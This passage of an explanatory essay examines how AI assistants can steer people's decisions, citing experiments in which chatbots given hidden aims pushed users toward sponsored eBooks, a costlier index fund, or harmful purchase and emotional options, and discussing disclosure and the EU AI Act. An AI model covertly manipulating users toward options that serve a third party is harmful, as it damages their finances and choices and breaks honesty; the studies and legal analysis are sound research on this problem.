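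The assistant's habit of opening with salary is harder to classify. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. Robert Noggle, who developed this account, counts paying too much attention to something less relevant as one such violation, and the salary habit may well cause it. But Noggle's definition requires the influencer to act intentionally, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Nobody intended the woman to forget her father, so on this account she was not manipulated.

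She could still have a complaint. Suppose the developer runs an experiment and learns that opening with salary leads more people to accept jobs they later regret. If it then leaves the assistant unchanged to save the cost of retraining, it can no longer say it didn't know. This would be closer to negligence than manipulation, but either would make the influence unacceptable.

### Chatbots told to promote one option

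One experiment has already tested something close to the advertisers' case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an eBook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were sponsored. A chatbot that tried to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, compared with ordinary placement in search results. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, people who picked one may have lost little.

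An experiment on harm needs an option that is worse for everyone who picks it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built one from two imaginary index funds. Their final sample had 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers tracking the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% at the end. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. What an investor keeps is

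(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both, so it can't affect which is better. For someone investing 100 units each period, the rest comes to

provider A: 98 × 0.91 = 89.18

provider B: 94 × 0.97 = 91.18

For someone investing 50 units, provider A is better, at 43.68 to 42.68, but above about 67 units the other provider is better. An investor's attitude to risk makes no difference.

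Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others had advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or from a person, and the adviser promoted a randomly chosen provider.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
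| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary participants in both directions. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and also less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The researchers told the chatbot which provider to favour but gave it no persuasion tactics.

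A chatbot could mislead even people who were good at the task. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse provider. Some of them may have been relying on a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower percentage fee, which happens to give the right answer for large investments but is easy to talk someone out of.

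However, at the average growth rate, the wrong choice cost an investor less than 9p, so few people had much reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. Real savers have more to lose and might take more care. They also face more complicated fees.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with hidden aims on a wider range of decisions. Its 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, one harmful option looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three GPT-4o assistants. The first tried to help, the second secretly aimed to steer them to a particular harmful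 option, and the third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

For purchases, the secret aim multiplied by 5.24 the odds that someone would rate the harmful option above the good one. If 20% of people talking to the helpful assistant would have done so, about 57% of those talking to the manipulative one would. For emotional problems, the figure was 5.52. With the tactics, the figures were 7.96 and 5.71, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics made the assistant more effective overall.

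Sabour and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Participants rated options for an invented person and had nothing at stake, and the assistants knew the participants' personality traits. For the emotional problems, the researchers had to judge which responses were harmful, and venting to a friend is less obviously a mistake than buying a product that doesn't exist. But the weak effect of the tactics agrees with the index-fund result, and a capable model can apparently influence people's choices when given only the wrong aim.

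### Does disclosure help?

Telling investors that the bank would profit made no detectable difference in the index-fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues note that sponsorship labels also did not significantly reduce persuasion in the eBook experiment, and warnings about biased autocomplete did not prevent it from shifting people's opinions.

A more specific disclosure seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared participants who were told only that they were talking to an AI with participants who were also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for. The second group could read the instructions word for word and saw a reminder banner throughout the conversation. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

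The index-fund investors knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. They had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which way to correct for it. Researchers could test whether this explains the difference by repeating the experiment and naming the fund that paid the bank. However, this might lead some investors to ignore the chatbot altogether. They would then do about as well as people without advice, which is better than following the chatbot to the worse fund but worse than following it to the better one. Disclosure can only limit the harm from a chatbot that has been given a bad goal, whereas changing the goal would let people keep the benefit of good advice.

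### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of this. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system when all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
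- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. The ban resembles Rudinow's account of manipulation but is much narrower, since it does not cover weaknesses such as a tendency to pick the first item on a list.

Both bans have applied since February 2025. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, left them in place. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that from 2 December 2026 the law also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, but these two bans don't concern framing.

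Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override it. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, lending and courts. As of December 2026, this requirement is not yet in force. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

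Article 14 of the EU AI Act won't protect someone who asks a chatbot about a job, because she isn't overseeing a high-risk system. It may also have only a modest effect on people who do oversee one. A judge can know about over-reliance and still follow a system's recommendation because she fears being blamed for rejecting it.

The first condition of the ban in Article 5 excludes most influence by framing alone. The order of a list is hardly subliminal, because users can see it even if they don't notice its effect. The salary habit isn't purposeful. The advertisers' list is the most likely to meet the condition, because presenting paid placements as the best meals for the user is arguably deceptive.

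Material distortion is easier to show for a group than for one person. In the index-fund experiment, the neutrally presented chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 29 percentage points, so at least 29 in every 100 investors chose a fund they would otherwise have rejected, but nobody can identify which investors those were. A regulator would also have to show that the framing impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. That is hard to show when the assistant chooses between two equivalent descriptions, such as a survival rate and a death rate, because the listener can work out one from the other. Impairment is more plausible when an assistant leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision.

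The harm also has to be significant. A slightly worse dinner wouldn't qualify, but a fund with higher fees could. Someone who puts £3,600 a year into a fund growing at 5% would have about £239,000 after 30 years. If extra fees cut the growth to 4.5%, she would have about £220,000. Losing nearly £20,000 might well count as significant harm, though a court would have to decide. The woman who takes the wrong job could lose something she values more, but she would struggle to prove that it was the wrong job.

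Framing alone would therefore rarely meet the Act's tests. The most likely exception is an assistant that conceals a paid interest, doesn't mention a fee and steers how someone invests their life savings. Greubel and colleagues note that EU financial law already goes further in such cases. A firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund based on an investor's circumstances must generally act in that investor's best interests, just as if an employee had given the advice. They also propose that a firm should not recommend a product when an equivalent one never pays less and sometimes pays more, unless the firm can document a reason specific to the client. A regulator could check this without proving that anyone was manipulated. But the check only works for products that differ solely in what they pay, so it couldn't be applied to an assistant that compares two cities by salary.
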